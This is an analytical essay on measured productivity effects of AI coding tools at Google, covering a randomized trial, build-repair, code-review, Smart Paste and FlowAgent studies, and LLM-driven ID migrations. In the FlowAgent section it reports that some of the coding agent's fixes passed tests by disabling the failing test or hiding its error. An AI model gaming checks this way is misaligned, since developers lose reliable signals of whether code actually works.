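In October 2026, six months after Pichai announced the 75% figure, the host of the *Big Technology Podcast* asked him to update the older 25% figure. Pichai said the number had become "like meaningless" because "every part of code we now touch is influenced by AI deeply" (quoted in Dominguez, 2026, *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours*).

Pichai's complaint is narrower than the ones above. He argues that once AI has some part in everything, a measure of its involvement stays near 100%. A measure of authorship could still change, but it gets harder to define when an engineer describes a change, an agent drafts it, the engineer edits the draft and the agent revises the edit. Pichai didn't say that the earlier percentages were misleading.

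*Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reports that Google now tracks productivity and quality. The quality measure Pichai mentioned was rollbacks, in which engineers undo a change already in the repository, usually because it broke something. He said rollbacks had fallen by about a third in the four weeks since Google launched its new model, Gemini 4 Argon. *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, a Chinese account of the interview by 龙, adds that code output rose by 30% over four weeks. Its term for output literally means "code sales volume", which may be a mishearing of "CLs" (changelists).

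Dominguez describes a one-third decrease in rollbacks, while 龙 describes a one-third decrease in the rollback rate. If output means changelists and did rise by 30%, a one-third fall in the number of rollbacks would mean that the rate per change fell by almost half (0.67/1.3 is about 0.51). A one-third fall in the rate would mean that the number fell by only about 13%.

Either would be good news for Google, and rollbacks are a better measure than characters because they reflect whether the code worked. But the comparison is weak evidence about Argon because it is a before-and-after figure with no control group, and four weeks is a short time for slow-developing bugs to appear. Pichai says engineers also used the new model on unusually complex projects, some involving millions of lines, so the mix of work changed along with the tool. Engineers can also fix a broken change by submitting a repair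 on top of it instead of rolling it back, which becomes more tempting when an agent can write the repair in minutes. Rollbacks would then fall and changelists would rise, even if just as many changes were breaking things.

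## What did the randomized trial of 96 engineers find?

In the summer of 2024, Paradis and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers the same programming task and had half of them use AI. They estimate that AI cut the time taken by about 21%, but the 95% interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more. Of the studies in Google's main publications on AI and its engineers, this is the only one that timed an entire assigned task.

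### Recruitment, training and tools

A team separate from the researchers recruited full-time software engineers by email in June and July 2024. Participants needed at least a year at Google, proficiency in C++ and some experience with the kind of system in the task. They also had to submit code to the monorepo and use Cider V as their main editor. These rules excluded people who would have spent the session learning Google's systems, so the trial provides no evidence about newcomers.

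Each engineer first answered a questionnaire about their background and their use of AI, then had up to half an hour of training on the AI tools. The researchers then randomly assigned 48 engineers to work with AI and 48 to work without it. Because the assignment came after the questionnaire, it couldn't affect the answers. Both groups had the training, so any difference between them comes from using the tools rather than from the training. The researchers also offered the training as an incentive to sign up, which may have attracted engineers who were already curious about AI.

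The AI group switched on three features in Cider V: AI Code Completion, Smart Paste, and Natural Language to Code, which resembles Transform Code. The control group switched all three off. Since the features were always on or off together, the trial can't show which saved time. The paper also doesn't report how much the AI group used each one.

Google already offered these features to all its engineers, so some people in the control group had to give up tools they used at work. That could slow them down more than if they had never had the tools, which would make AI look more useful than it is. Of the 13 areas of work on the questionnaire, such as writing code, debugging and planning, participants used AI more than once a week in only about three on average, so the effect is probably modest.

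### The task and the timing

The researchers started from a task that Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues had given to freelance programmers in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), and looked for one closer to daily work at Google. Eight engineers tried the new task before the trial, four of them with AI. The researchers expected it to take between 30 minutes and two and a half hours.

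Participants received an unfinished changelist of ten files and 474 lines. They had to add a service that logs messages from a fictional product to Google's internal file storage, following instructions for the server and the log format. This meant making matching changes to the code, the data structure, the build files and the tests, then building and testing the result. None of the participants knew the code, so they also had to find out how Google usually builds such services. The task was complete when all tests passed.

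The researchers took the times from Google's logs. They counted time in the workspace that the engineer created for the study and in related tools such as Code Search and debuggers, up to the engineer's last action in the editor. Logs are more reliable than people's memories of how long they worked, but they presumably miss time spent thinking away from the screen, and they would include any time an engineer spent tidying the code after the tests passed.

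### Where the 21% comes from

The 47 engineers who finished with AI took 96 minutes on average, and the 46 who finished without it took 114, so the AI group took 18 minutes (16%) less. One engineer in the AI group and two in the control group didn't finish. The standard errors of the two averages are 9.3 and 8.1 minutes, so the standard error of the difference is about 12 minutes. The 95% interval runs from roughly 6 minutes lost to 42 minutes saved, so this comparison of raw times is compatible with no effect.

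Paradis and colleagues compared the logarithms of the times instead. This is common for such data because a few very slow sessions can dominate an ordinary average. A difference between logarithms also corresponds to a ratio of times, which suits the question because AI is more likely to save a certain fraction of the time a task takes than a fixed number of minutes. On this scale the difference was statistically significant (t = 2.11, p = 0.038). If the tools had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 4% of trials. The paper lists the average log time as 4.6 for the AI group and 4.3 for the control group, but these numbers are swapped, since the other results show that the AI group was faster.

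The researchers then used regressions, which estimate the effect of AI while adjusting for other differences between the engineers:

log(time on task) = constant + β × AI + terms for other traits

The variable AI is 1 for an engineer in the AI group and 0 for one in the control group. An engineer with AI takes e^β times as long as a similar engineer without it, so a negative β means the work takes less time with AI. Paradis and colleagues ran three versions of the model with different adjustments.

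| Adjusted for | β (standard error) | Time saved | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily coding hours, seniority, prior AI use | −0.24 (0.14) | 21% | No (p = 0.086) |
| Use of C++, experience with logging systems | −0.30 (0.14) | 26% | Yes |
| All five | −0.25 (0.14) | 22% | No |

The paper reports 96 engineers in its regressions, which therefore appear to include the three who didn't finish. The two regressions that adjust for C++ can include at most 95, because one engineer's answer about C++ is missing.

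Paradis and colleagues prefer the first version because it fits the data best, although it explains only about a tenth of the variation in log times. Its coefficient of −0.24 gives the 21% cut in time, since e^−0.24 is about 0.79, which is equivalent to a speed factor of about 1.27. The coefficient's interval, from −0.51 to 0.03, corresponds to speed factors from 1.67 down to 0.97.

The abstract makes the result sound firmer than it is. It says that AI "significantly shortened" the time and gives 21% as the best estimate, but the significant result comes from the simple comparison, while the 21% comes from a regression whose result isn't significant. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a study of how easy AI-assisted code is to maintain, notes that the effect lost its significance after adjustment for developer proficiency and task familiarity. Task familiarity wasn't the reason, though, because the effect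 is still significant after adjusting only for task-related traits.

The two estimates differ mostly because of coding hours. By chance, 44% of the AI group said they coded for five or more hours a day, compared with 28% of the control group. In the preferred regression, engineers who coded that much needed 32% less time than the others (a coefficient of −0.38), whichever group they were in. This imbalance would lower the AI group's average log time by about 0.16 × 0.38, or 0.06, even if AI had no effect, which accounts for the whole gap between the unadjusted estimate of −0.30 and the adjusted estimate of −0.24. Such an imbalance is not surprising with only 96 people, but it makes the adjusted estimate better.

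The estimates with and without adjustment are similar in size, and most of the interval lies on the side of a saving, so the 5% threshold should not carry too much weight. The bigger problem is that the trial was small for the effect it found. With a standard error of 0.14, it had an 80% chance of a significant result only if the true saving was about a third. If the tools really save 21%, a trial this size would fail to find a significant effect more often than not, and Google would have needed about 250 engineers for an 80% chance. Paradis and colleagues say that the trial was large enough to test the main effect, which would be true if they expected a saving close to the 56% that Peng and colleagues had found.

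The shortest recorded time, 4.4 minutes, is also suspicious, because the task should have taken at least 30. Perhaps the engineer gave up, or the logs missed most of the work. On the log scale, this time is more than four standard deviations below the average, so it has a large influence on the estimate. If the engineer was in the AI group, it would account for about a quarter of the estimated effect (roughly 0.06). If the engineer was in the control group, leaving them out would increase the estimated benefit of AI.

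Google's managers may care more about total hours saved than about the typical engineer's proportional saving. The 16% difference between the ordinary averages is then more relevant than the 21%, because slow sessions use up a lot of hours. But the 16% isn't adjusted for the AI group's head start, so the true saving in total hours could be below 16%.

### Did some engineers gain more than others?

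The abstract mentions an "interesting effect" in which engineers who code more hours a day were faster with AI, but the body of the paper describes this effect as "large but not significant". Engineers who code a lot were faster at the task in general, and that result is significant. It is much less certain that AI helped them more than it helped others.

To test it, Paradis and colleagues added an interaction term, which lets the effect of AI differ between heavy coders and everyone else. AI saved about 13% of the time for engineers who coded up to four hours a day and about 35% for those who coded five or more. The difference is large, but the interaction coefficient of −0.29 has a standard error of 0.29, so the data are compatible with heavy coders benefiting much more than the others or somewhat less. Only about 35 of the 96 engineers were heavy coders, and they were split between the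 trial's two groups.

The researchers call their hypothesis "partially supported", partly because the regression as a whole was significant (p = 0.018). That is a test of whether AI, coding hours and their interaction together help to explain the times. Coding hours alone could make the regression significant even if AI helped everyone equally, so the result isn't evidence for the interaction.

Their explanation is still plausible, because the tools of 2024 required engineers to check and edit a lot of generated code, and people who work with code all day may do this faster. Peng and colleagues also found that programmers who coded more hours a day benefited most from AI, and their result was significant.

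More senior engineers were also faster, spending 15% less time on task with each step up Google's job levels, which ran from 3 to 7 in the trial. But the benefit of AI didn't differ detectably between levels (p = 0.71). Paradis and colleagues reject their hypothesis that senior engineers would gain more, yet in the discussion they suggest that senior engineers "may work even faster" with the tools, which a result this weak doesn't support.

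Studies elsewhere suggest the opposite. Peng and colleagues found signs that less experienced programmers gained more. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) also found larger gains among junior developers at Microsoft, although the difference from senior developers was not significant there either. Paradis and colleagues suggest that AI couldn't yet make up for a lack of skill on a complex task. All of these studies may also have had too few people to settle the question.

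Engineers who already used AI often were no faster at the task, and AI didn't help them detectably more (p = 0.24). Paradis and colleagues acknowledge that the trial may have been too small to find such a difference. They also suggest that the tools were easy enough for beginners to catch up quickly, or that the tools offered little for experts to master. The questionnaire may also have made a difference harder to detect, because it counted the areas in which people used AI but didn't measure how well they used the three features in the trial.

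### From one task to everyday work

The trial's strengths are that its participants were professional engineers working in their usual editor and on Google's own infrastructure, and that 97% of them finished. Such experiments are hard to arrange. Collin Green explained in an August 2026 interview with Verdecchia and Bogner (2026), in *Empirical Software Engineering in Practice*, that Google can't just tell a tenth of its engineers to work differently for a study, because they have important work to do. Most of his team's research is therefore observational. Paradis and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using a product that didn't exist.

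The trial's result comes from a single task. Its 95% interval reflects differences between engineers but not between tasks, so the true uncertainty about AI's effect on work at Google is larger than the interval. The task probably suits AI fairly well, because it has clear instructions and a known solution, and Google's engineers have presumably written many similar logging services. Paradis and colleagues warn that real work often has no obvious or definitive solution. They also had to keep the task under three hours, which ruled out projects that take weeks.

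The unfamiliar code may also have made AI look more useful. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial of developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. Their tasks took 19% longer with AI, and the slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues consider their results compatible with large time savings in unfamiliar code. A Google engineer who has maintained the same service for years may therefore save less time than the trial's participants did. But the two trials also used different tools and tasks, so we can't be sure that familiarity explains the whole difference.

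The trial measured quality only by whether the code passed its tests. Code that passes can still be hard to read or maintain, and a reviewer might have sent some of it back. If AI made such code more common, some of the time saved would be lost during review, which the trial didn't include. Becker and colleagues did count the time developers spent on changes after review. Paradis and colleagues say they didn't explore code quality. Quality is hard to measure, and Green's colleague Ciera Jaspan told Verdecchia and Bogner that Google still has no good way to measure it from logs. But with only 93 finished changelists, the researchers could have asked reviewers to grade each one without telling them whether its author had used AI.

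The trial also wasn't blinded, since engineers can see whether AI is suggesting code. Those in the AI group may have worked harder because they knew that colleagues wanted to show what the tools could do. Those in the control group had just learned to use the tools and then had to switch them off, which is unlikely to have motivated them. Logs and automatic tests prevent the researchers' hopes from affecting the measurements, but they don't prevent these effects on the engineers.

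Finally, the trial tested the tools of summer 2024. None of the three features could work through the whole task, as a coding agent can. Paradis and colleagues expected the effect to grow as the tools improved and engineers got better at using them, and called the true figure a "moving target". The 21% is therefore a poor guide to how much time Google's engineers save with agents in 2026.

Repeating such a trial has become harder. In the follow-up experiment that METR (2026) started in August 2025, more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for 10 developers from the original study and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR believes the true savings are probably larger because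 the experiment missed the people and tasks that benefit most.

One solution METR is considering is to give every participant a fixed task, as Google did. Participants couldn't hold back tasks because they wouldn't choose them, but they could still refuse to take part.

### Comparison with the 56% and 26% estimates

Paradis and colleagues compare their 21% with the results of two studies of GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as programmers type. They describe it as much smaller than the 56% Peng and colleagues found but in line with the 26% Cui and colleagues found. The 21% and 56% are cuts in time, while the 26% is a rise in output, so the table converts all three into speed factors.

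| | Paradis and colleagues | Peng and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 96 Google engineers | 95 freelancers | 4,867 developers at three companies |
| Work | Adding a service to existing code | Writing a small web server | Their normal jobs |
| Measure | Time on task | Time until all tests passed | Pull requests per week |
| Reported effect | 21% less time | 56% less time | 26% more pull requests |
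| Speed factor | 1.27 | 2.26 | 1.26 |
| 95% interval for the factor | 0.97 to 1.67 | 1.27 to 9.1 | 1.06 to 1.46 |

Peng and colleagues, most of whom worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, hired freelancers in 2022 to write a toy web server in JavaScript. It didn't have to handle real network traffic, but it had to pass 12 tests. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and those without it took 161.

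Those averages cover only 70 of the 95 freelancers, 35 in each group, because the rest didn't complete both the task and the survey. Google's trial lost only three people. Losing a quarter of the freelancers weakens the benefit of random assignment, since the people who finished with AI may differ from those who finished without it.

Paradis and colleagues think the effect was larger mainly because the freelancers varied more in experience and skill than Google's engineers. The difference in tasks seems at least as important. Becker and colleagues point out that a basic web server is unlike most programming work and probably resembles much of the code AI models are trained on. Google's researchers deliberately chose a harder task. The two intervals also overlap, so chance could explain much of the difference.

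Cui and colleagues counted pull requests during ordinary work instead of setting a task. Their 26% figure combines estimates of 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at a third company, and only Microsoft's is statistically significant by itself. Another experiment at Accenture ended early because of layoffs, and including it would lower the combined figure to 21%.

The 26% applies to developers who took up Copilot, not to everyone with access. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks. The researchers therefore scaled up the effect of access to account for people who didn't take it up. For example, if access raises average output by 10% and 40% of people take it up, the estimated effect on those people is 25%. Google told everyone in its trial's AI group to use the tools, so it didn't need this step.

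Pull requests, like changelists, vary in size, so developers can raise the count by splitting their work. Doing so couldn't improve the result in Google's trial, because every engineer had to produce the same thing.

The freelancers' 56% saving in time in the earlier Copilot study is a 126% gain in speed, so the 26% gain that Cui and colleagues found is only about a fifth as large. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, mixes time saved with speed gained when it reports that Cui and colleagues roughly halved the earlier figure.

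The close match between 1.27 at Google and 1.26 in the study by Cui and colleagues is probably a coincidence, given how wide the intervals are. The Google figure is for speed on a single task, while the other is for weekly output. Coding takes up only part of the week, so a tool that makes it 1.27 times as fast should raise weekly output by less than 27%, unless engineers spend most of the time they save on more coding. If the tools in the two studies were equally useful, the factor for weekly output should therefore be smaller than the factor for a single task.

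## Do AI fixes for reviews, builds and pasted code save time?

Google has measured much smaller time savings from these tools in everyday work than the trial's 21%. AI repairs for broken builds cut active coding time by about 2%, and automated comments on coding practice had no detectable effect on review time. Google has published how often engineers use the tools that answer reviewers' comments, adjust pasted code and repair failing tests, but not how much time those tools save.

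### Broken builds

The best evidence here is Johnston and Tang's randomized build-repair experiment. Each of the model's training examples paired broken code and its error messages with the edit an engineer had made to fix it. Automatic filters remove repairs that look poor or might introduce a security weakness before engineers see them.

Over the 11 weeks, the half of Google's developers with access spent about 2% less active coding time and 2% less shepherding time on each changelist, and submitted about 2% more changelists per week. All three effects were statistically significant, but Johnston and Tang don't publish confidence intervals. Submitting 2% more changelists with 2% less coding time on each leaves total coding time about the same, so these developers seem to have finished more work in the same hours. Adopters of Transform Code, by contrast, seem to have spent more time coding.

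Johnston and Tang also checked whether the repairs made code less safe. They compared changes that used AI repairs with changes that didn't, and found no detectable difference in the rate of rollbacks or in new sanitizer failures. Sanitizers are tools that catch problems such as memory corruption while code runs. This comparison is weaker than the one for speed, because engineers chose when to apply a repair. Rollbacks and new sanitizer failures are also probably rare, so a small increase would be hard to detect.

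### Why the average moves so little

A repair tool can save at most the time engineers spend on repairs. *DeepDelta* (Mesbah, Rice and colleagues, 2019) studied Java builds at Google from early 2018. About a fifth of builds failed, and the most common error, a name the compiler didn't recognize, took about five minutes of active work to fix. It also cites an earlier finding that developers run 7 to 10 builds a day.

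Suppose an engineer runs ten builds a day, two of them fail, and each failure takes five minutes to fix. If the engineer codes for four hours a day, fixing broken builds takes up 10 of 240 minutes, or about 4%.

average saving = share of time spent on the problem × fraction of that time the tool removes

A perfect tool would therefore save 4% of coding time, and a tool that removed half of the repair work would save 2%.

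The measured 2% is surprisingly high if broken builds take up 4% of coding time, because AI probably didn't remove half of that work. After the launch, only about 34% of developers who had a broken build in a given month applied an AI repair. But the four hours are an assumption, and a failed build often contains several errors, so the true share may be higher than 4%. Johnston and Tang suspect that the tool helps most with difficult errors, for which engineers would otherwise have to search for an answer. That is plausible, since five minutes is only an average, and the slowest repair of an unrecognized name in the 2018 data took over four hours.

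The same reasoning explains much of the gap between the field and lab results. In the randomized trial, the AI group had its tools switched on throughout a task that was almost entirely coding. The build-repair experiment averages over everyone with access, including people who never applied a repair. Code completion, which engineers can use whenever they type, cut coding iteration time by 6%, a result between the other two. The tools also differed. The trial was so imprecise that a 2% saving lies well within its 95% interval, so its result doesn't contradict that of the build-repair experiment.

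Several small tools can save more time together than one alone, but less than the sum of their separate savings. For example, if code completion prevents an error that would have broken the build, there is nothing for the repair tool to fix.

### Answering reviewers' comments

Code review seems to offer more room to save time, since authors actively work on each change for about an hour after requesting review. Frömmgen and Kharatyan found that this time grows almost in proportion to the number of comments.

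Google's tool inserts the reviewer's comment into the code at the line it refers to and prompts a model for an edit that resolves it. The training examples are old comments paired with the edits that the code's authors made in response. Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues (2024) found in *Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning* that the model answered more comments correctly when they trained it only on comments that the code's author had accepted with "Done."

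The model gives each edit a probability, and the tool shows only edits above a threshold. To set the threshold, Google runs the model on old reviews that weren't in its training data and checks how often its edits match what the authors did. At a target precision of 50%, half of the edits above the threshold are correct. A higher target means fewer wrong suggestions but leaves more comments without a suggestion. Google began with a target of 70%, which early users found too cautious, and lowered it to 50%. It lowered the target again, to 40%, once reviewers could reject bad edits before the author saw them.

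| Share of all human reviewers' comments | First version | With reviewer preview |
|---|---|---|
| The model suggests an edit | 34.3% | 49.0% |
| The reviewer lets it through | (no such step) | 33.1% |
| The author opens the edit | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| The author applies it | 4.9% | 7.5% |

Authors opened edits equally often in both versions but applied more of them in the second. Reviewers had removed many bad edits by then. Authors could also see a small preview without opening the edit, so they probably opened mainly the ones they wanted. Chandra and Tabachnyk report that AI was helping to resolve over 8% of comments by June 2024.

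Even if the author spent all 60 minutes on reviewers' comments, and AI resolved 7.5% of those comments with no effort from the author, it would save only 4.5 minutes per change. The actual saving is probably smaller, because authors still have to check the edits and the model probably does best on easy comments.

Frömmgen and Kharatyan expected the tool to save hundreds of thousands of hours a year by resolving hundreds of thousands of comments. That is on the order of an hour per comment, as long as an author spends on a whole review. The projection is more believable with the 2024 figure from Frömmgen and colleagues of tens of millions of comments a year. If there are 20 million, AI resolves 1.5 million of them, and saving eight minutes on each would save 200,000 hours.

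The 2023 post announced a 12-week A/B test of the tool's effect on productivity. The 2024 paper describes a three-month deployment to half of Google's engineers and reports how many edits they applied, but not how much time they saved.

### Automated comments on coding practice

AutoCommenter writes review comments instead of answering them. Its model reads a file and predicts where the code departs from good practice and which of Google's guidelines applies. It learned from about 800,000 examples based on comments in which human reviewers had linked to a guideline.

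Vijayvergiya, Salawa and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review*, measured the usefulness of the tool's comments by the buttons developers clicked. A thumbs up or a reviewer's "Please fix" counted as useful, and a thumbs down counted against the tool. Among about 3,000 volunteers, the useful share stopped rising at 54%. The researchers then asked 15 developers to rate about 370 of the comments and found that some guidelines kept producing unhelpful ones, such as requests to add a missing full stop, which few developers want to return to their editor to fix. After the team switched off 22 guidelines and rewrote the summaries of others, the useful share rose to about 80%.

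Developers gave feedback on only about 10% of AutoCommenter's comments in the review tool, so the researchers also looked at what happened to the code. Half of the comments no longer applied to the submitted code. In a sample of 40 such cases, the code's author had fixed the problem in 80%, which suggests that authors resolve about 40% of the comments overall.

Google gave the tool to a random half of its developers starting in July 2023. It had no significant effect on how long reviews lasted, how much time developers actively spent on them, or how many rounds they took. Vijayvergiya and colleagues found a slight gain in coding speed, which they think may come from developers consulting the documentation less often. They don't give the size of the gain, and testing several outcomes makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance.

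AutoCommenter commented on only about 4% of changed files in the review tool, so it was unlikely to have a large effect on the average review. Each comment also gives the code's author extra work, even if it saves a human reviewer from writing it. The tool may still have improved the code, but the experiment's measures of review time wouldn't show that.

### Pasted code

Smart Paste adjusts pasted code to fit its new surroundings, for example by renaming a variable. Forte and Revaj (2024) studied its use by about 40,000 engineers in *Smart Paste for context-aware adjustments to pasted code*. The model had a sufficiently confident suggestion for about 48 of every 100 pastes, and the suggestion stayed on the screen for at least half a second in 16. Engineers accepted 42.5% of the suggestions shown for that long, which is 6.9% of all pastes.

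Many suggestions disappeared because engineers moved the cursor before they had time to read them. Google fixed this partly by keeping each suggestion visible for at least 1.5 seconds, which raised the acceptance rate. The rate had reached 45% by October 2025, according to *Smart Paste* (Nguyen, Revaj and colleagues, 2025). The model had also improved enough for Google to drop its confidence threshold.

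Nguyen and colleagues report that an accepted suggestion changes 22 characters on average and that Smart Paste accounts for over 1% of all code written at Google. Chandra and Tabachnyk put the share at about 2% in 2024, but they counted only code in the editor and excluded pasted text from the total, so Smart Paste's contribution may not have fallen.

Neither study measured time. A suggestion that saves 22 characters of typing saves five and a half seconds at four characters a second. In 2024 engineers accepted hundreds of thousands of suggestions a week. Even 900,000 a week would be about 23 for each of 40,000 engineers, which would save each about two minutes of typing, minus the time spent reading suggestions. Smart Paste can save more when it spares someone a search. For example, engineers have learned to paste in a file path, which the tool turns into a correct import statement.

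Nguyen and colleagues also found that 58% of the text added by Smart Paste and 54% of the text added by code completion was still in the file 30 minutes later. Within half an hour, then, engineers delete or replace almost half of the completion text they accept, and the published 2024 formula for the AI share of code doesn't subtract that loss. Engineers also rewrite what they type themselves, but the researchers don't report how much of that remains.

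### Failing tests

Google's newer tools deal with tests that fail after an engineer uploads a change. Integration tests check whether several programs work together. When one fails, Auto-Diagnose, launched across the company in May 2025, reads the logs and posts a likely cause in the review tool. These failures are a good target because developers often report spending more than an hour diagnosing one. In *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google*, Ziftci, Greene and colleagues (2026) had three experts check 71 diagnoses, and 64 were correct. The median diagnosis took 56 seconds to appear.

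The claim that users found the tool unhelpful in only 5.8% of cases is based on 30 "Not helpful" clicks out of the 517 times Google's developers clicked a feedback button, across almost 225,000 runs. Most of the 517 clicks were reviewers pressing "Please fix". Only 81 were authors rating the diagnosis, and 37% of those ratings were "Not helpful". With so few ratings, neither percentage reliably measures how much the tool helps.

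FlowAgent is a coding agent that starts automatically when a test fails and tries to repair the code for up to 30 minutes. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) reports the agent's results since October 2025.

| Stage | Changes |
|---|---|
| Tests failed | 2,567,829 |
| FlowAgent attempted a repair | 781,874 |
| It found a fix that passed the tests | 421,818 |
| It posted the fix in time | 295,508 |
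| A developer opened the fix | 65,069 |
| A developer applied it | 28,554 |

FlowAgent doesn't attempt to fix most changes with failing tests, because it skips changes made by automated programs, very large changes and tests that were already failing. Developers applied fixes to 1.1% of all changes with failing tests, or 3.7% of those that FlowAgent attempted. If each applied fix saved half an hour, the average saving would be about a minute per attempted change. The real saving is unknown because there was no control group. It could be larger than this estimate, because some developers read the explanation and then type the fix themselves.

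In a test on 195 failures, three experts judged 67% of FlowAgent's fixes correct. Some of the other fixes made the tests pass by disabling the failing test or hiding its error. *Abstain and Validate* (2025) describes two filters for a similar repair system at Google, one that skips bugs the AI is unlikely to fix and one that rejects unconvincing repairs. On 174 bugs reported by people, using both filters raised the success rate by up to 39 percentage points. Like a higher confidence threshold, the filters do this by attempting or showing fewer repairs, so they save developers from reading bad fixes but don't produce more good ones.

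FlowAgent discarded about 126,000 working fixes because the developer had edited or submitted the change before the fix was ready. Its median successful fix took almost ten minutes, and in a quarter of cases developers edited their change within seven minutes of the failure.

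## How did language models help migrate integer IDs?

Three Google developers estimated that AI halved the time they needed to move ID numbers to a larger data type. This is a much bigger saving than Google measured for build repairs or code completion, but it is an estimate made without timings or a control group.

### Why the IDs had to change

Google Ads uses dozens of kinds of ID number, such as those for users, merchants and campaigns. Engineers originally stored them as 32-bit integers, which can't go above 2,147,483,647. *Accelerating code migrations with AI* (Nikolov and Taneja, 2024) explains that Google came to expect these IDs to run out much sooner than it had thought. Switching to 64-bit integers, which go up to about nine quintillion, would provide enough IDs, but the IDs appear in tens of thousands of places across thousands of files. *How is Google using AI for internal code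 migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) estimates that changing them by hand would take hundreds of engineering years.

Suppose a theatre ticket company gives each ticket a number called ticket_id, which is negative for resold tickets. The company defines ticket_id in a protocol buffer, Google's format for data that programs store or send to each other. The rest of its code is in Java, where a 32-bit integer is an "int" and a 64-bit one is a "long".

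| Where | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the field | int32 ticket_id | int64 ticket_id |
| Ticket page | int id = ticket.getTicketId() | long id = ticket.getTicketId() |
| Resale check | Reads bit 31 | Reads bit 63 |
| Test of an ordinary ticket | setTicketId(1) | setTicketId(10000000001L) |

If someone changes only the definition, the ticket page no longer builds, so the mistake is easy to notice. The resale check is more dangerous. The sign bit is bit 31 (counting from zero) in a 32-bit number and bit 63 in a 64-bit number. If the function that reads the bit already accepts 64-bit numbers, the old check still builds, but it treats ticket 3,000,000,000 as resold because bit 31 of that number is 1.

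Google had already migrated one ID by hand, which took about two years. Its developers searched for the ID with regular expressions (text patterns). *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that such patterns match irrelevant code and miss things that need changing. A search for ticket_id also matches the unrelated field ticket_id_printed, and a search for getTicketId can find the line with the resale check but can't detect that the 31 on it is wrong. The developers then had to inspect every match, edit the code and its tests, and investigate each test that failed.

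Google also has older tools that analyse code without running it and then apply fixed rewriting rules. Nikolov and Taneja say these work well when the edits are all similar. The ID migration doesn't fit because the IDs are often declared as ordinary integers, so their type doesn't distinguish them from a price or a count. A more thorough analysis could trace how each value flows through the program. Ziftci and colleagues rejected this because it would take too much work to write and maintain rules for code that thousands of developers had written in different styles over many years.

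Leaving each team to migrate its own code is not much better. *Large-Scale Changes*, a chapter in Google's book on engineering, warns that such migrations are unlikely to finish, partly because engineers copy existing code into new code and so spread the old version. It recommends a central team with an interest in removing the old system. The ID migration worked this way, with a few developers changing many other teams' code.

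### How the system migrates one ID

The system takes an ID such as ticket_id and runs every night until it finds nothing left to migrate. It first uses Kythe, an index of Google's code that records where each name is used, to find direct references to ticket_id, such as the line on the ticket page. It then looks for references to those references, such as the function that contains the line and the code that calls that function, up to five steps away. Beyond that, the list gets very long and contains little of use. Nikolov and colleagues describe a version that stopped at three steps.

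The resulting list is deliberately too long, so the system sorts it with simple rules. One pattern marks the test that uses ticket number 1 as "not migrated", because 1 fits into 32 bits. The line where a function begins is "irrelevant". The ticket page and the resale check are "relevant", meaning they use the ID and may need an edit. Anything the rules can't sort is "left over" for a developer, who records a decision that the system uses the next night. Once the test uses a number too large for 32 bits, the same pattern marks it as irrelevant, so the list shrinks as the work proceeds.

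The system then sends each file with relevant or unmigrated lines to a version of Gemini, Google's language model, trained further on Google's code with the DIDACT method. Ziftci and colleagues didn't train it for this task. They only prompt it, in a few English sentences, to make the ID a long, update the code that uses it, and replace the IDs in tests with numbers above ten billion, keeping negative ones negative. Comments in the file mark the lines that probably need work, but the model can edit any line, including ones the search missed. For example, if a test calculates a ticket number on one line and uses it three lines later, Kythe may find only the later line, but the model's input includes both.

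The model returns a list of edits, and the system applies them with some tolerance for small errors in the surrounding text. The system makes three attempts at each file because the model's output varies even at the setting meant to minimize randomness. It then runs six checks, starting with those that use the fewest resources.

| The edit must | An edit to the ticket code that would fail |
|---|---|
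| Arrive | The file is too long for the model to read |
| Change more than spacing | The model only splits a line in two |
| Parse, and alter the code's structure | The model drops a bracket, or only adds a comment |
| Be necessary, according to the model itself | The model changes a price, then answers "No" when asked whether the change was needed |
| Build | The model leaves one variable as an int |
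| Pass the tests | A test still expects the old ticket number |

The system picks one attempt at random if several pass, and a developer edits the file by hand if none does. The toolkit in the 2024 post did more to get a passing edit. It tried several prompts in parallel, and when a build or test failed, it could send the error to the model and request a repair.

These checks can't catch everything. Suppose the model fails to change the resale check from bit 31 to bit 63, but updates the tests as prompted, to 10,000,000,001 for an ordinary ticket and −10,000,000,001 for a resold one. Bit 31 is 0 in the first number and 1 in the second, so the faulty check gives the right answer both times and the tests pass. Ticket 3,000,000,000 would still be misread as resold, because its bit 31 is 1. Catching the error would take a person or a test that used a number like that.

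A developer on the migration team inspects every edit, corrects the files where necessary and groups them into changelists. The teams that own the code then review the changelists in Critique, as they would any other change.

### What the model contributed to 39 migrations

Ziftci and colleagues report on 39 IDs that three developers migrated with this system over twelve months. The migrations ranged from a single changelist that altered one file to 185 changelists in five programming languages, with a median of seven changelists.

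| Who edited the files | Changelists | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model | 214 | 36.0% |
| The model, then a person | 229 | 38.5% |
| Only people | 152 | 25.5% |
| Total | 595 | 100% |

According to the abstract, the model generated 74.45% of the changelists, including 229 that people then altered. A changelist counts as the model's work however much developers changed it afterwards. Just over a third of all the changelists were submitted exactly as the model wrote them.

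To deal with this, the researchers also counted edits, meaning single characters inserted, deleted or replaced. Changing int32 to int64 takes two edits. They counted the differences between the original file and the model's version as the model's edits, and the differences between the model's version and the one the developer submitted as human edits. By this measure, the model made 69.46% of the 93,574 edits.

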